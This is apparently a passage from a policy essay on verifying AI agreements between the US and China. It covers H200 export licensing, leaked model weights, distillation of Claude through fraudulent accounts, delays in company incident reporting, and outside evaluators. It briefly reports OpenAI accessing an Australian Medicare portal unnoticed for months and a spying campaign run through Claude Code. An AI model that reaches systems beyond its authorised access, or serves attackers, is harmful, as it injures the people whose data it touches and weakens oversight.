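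The rule that followed, in the Federal Register (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had until then presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips, and it now reviews applications case by case. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and it sets further conditions:

| Condition | Who does the checking | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
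| The chips are no more capable than declared | An independent American laboratory, on a sample from each shipment | What the chips do after they arrive |
| China and Macau receive at most half as many as American customers | The exporter certifies the numbers | Whether that many is safe |
| No prohibited military use | The exporter certifies, and US agencies review the application | Whether the buyer later works for the army |
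| No unauthorised remote users | The buyer screens its own customers | Whether the buyer screens them honestly |

Of these checks, only the laboratory test is carried out by someone independent of the sale, and it ends before the chips leave the United States. After that, the system depends heavily on a Chinese company's own procedures. The limit on quantity doesn't require the buyer's cooperation, but it rises with American sales. If American customers received 200,000 H200s, China could receive 100,000, enough to perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40 per cent of their top speed.

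Supporters argue that the sales earn money and keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump has acknowledged that China will develop its own chips if the United States refuses to supply them. But a customer that expects the supply to stop has reason to develop its own chips anyway. Opponents reply that even older chips add computing power that China's army could use. The Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren want Congress to have more say over such decisions. Their AI Overwatch Act would also bar sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's next generation, the Blackwell, for at least 18 months.

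The administration is divided over enforcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. When BIS, part of Lutnick's department, announced the remote-access rule, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (BIS 2026).

Much of this dispute is about the size of the possible loss, meaning how much an H200 adds to China's military strength, and no inspection could settle that. There is also little evidence about whether the conditions work, because Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Washington has several times changed how much risk it will tolerate, but it appears to have learned little so far about how large the risk is.

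### Weights and answers

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take back the copies others already have, whereas a chip supplier can at least refuse further sales. Any conditions on how those copies are used therefore rest on the licence. Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use, but in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could do little about it. The breach came to light because the researchers had published a paper. A team that kept quiet would probably have escaped notice, so the known cases are a poor guide to the total number.

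The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the government never enforced it, and the remote-access rule formally removed it. Keeping unpublished weights from a rival therefore depends mainly on companies' own security.

Keeping the weights secret does not fully protect a model either, because its answers can be used to train another one. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University trained a small Llama model on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. The project, Alpaca, cost less than $600, and the result behaved much like OpenAI's model on simple requests. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) found that such copies picked up the original's style much better than its knowledge. Imitation therefore works best for a developer that already has a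 capable model to improve, and a rival state's leading companies are more likely to have one than a small group of amateurs.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying abilities from its Claude models. By Anthropic's count, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary business customer could easily exceed, so the provider has to look for patterns across accounts. Outsiders cannot easily check these figures. If they are roughly right, Anthropic detected the copying only after the developers had collected much of the material.

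Some leakage is therefore close to certain under an agreement that lets a rival use a model over the internet. This leakage belongs in the fixed cost c in the earlier inequality, alongside the chance of misuse. Limits on the number of questions reduce leakage but also make access less useful to honest customers.

### How soon companies report

Governments mostly learn what happens inside AI companies from the companies themselves. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The company did not find out until August, and it reported the access to the Australian government in September, two to four months after it happened. Faster reporting once OpenAI knew would have removed only part of that delay.

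In the spying campaign that used Claude Code, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and published an account in mid-November. In between, it investigated and warned those affected, so a late public report does not necessarily mean that nobody acted. Companies can also be late with routine disclosures. Google agreed in 2023 to publish safety information about its important new models, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before publishing the document that described the model's safety tests.

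Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Because the 15 days start at discovery, a company that monitors its systems poorly can meet the deadline and still report months after the incident. The deadline therefore doesn't ensure timely detection, which has to be measured from the incident itself.

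Outside evaluators could shorten that interval if they had continuous access. In September 2026 AI companies promised to admit outside evaluators and auditors. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already examined OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. It could read the model's reasoning and received background information that outsiders seldom get, but in return OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. That resembles managed access, except that a host in an arms inspection may cover its secrets but doesn't edit the inspectors' findings. The September promises will be more useful if evaluators can see systems that are still in training, choose what to examine, and report to a government without the company's approval.

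### From customers to rivals

Washington has power over all these companies. Congress could question Huang for 11 hours, BIS can stop a company's exports, and a developer that lies to a regulator risks prosecution. Washington has no such power over the Chinese government, so a promise that OpenAI or Nvidia keeps is weak evidence that Beijing would keep a similar one. Failures are stronger evidence, because if American officials can't establish within two years where a friendly country's data centre company sent its chips, they would find it harder still to trace chips that a rival government was hiding.

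An agreement would also have advantages that export controls lack. BIS often depends on sellers and middlemen who profit from not checking where the chips go. Under a treaty, the state that holds the chips would declare them and give inspectors a right of access in exchange for something it wanted. Commercial practice can show what tracking and attestation cost and how often they fail on real hardware, but not how well they would work against a government that had the chips in its own buildings for years.

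So far the United States and China have agreed only to talk about AI. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the American one uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence". Shortly before the leaders' November meeting, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither government has described verification as an aim.

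Trump and Xi Jinping met at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower commitment to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing. Neither commitment included a means of verification. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

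The incident channel resembles the centres through which the United States and Russia still warn each other of missile launches. A launch is hard to hide from satellites, so each government can tell when the other has failed to send a warning. Satellites may not detect an AI incident, and the government that should send the warning may not know about it. That government can't send a warning until a company has told it about the incident, and OpenAI took about two months to learn what had happened in the Medicare portal.
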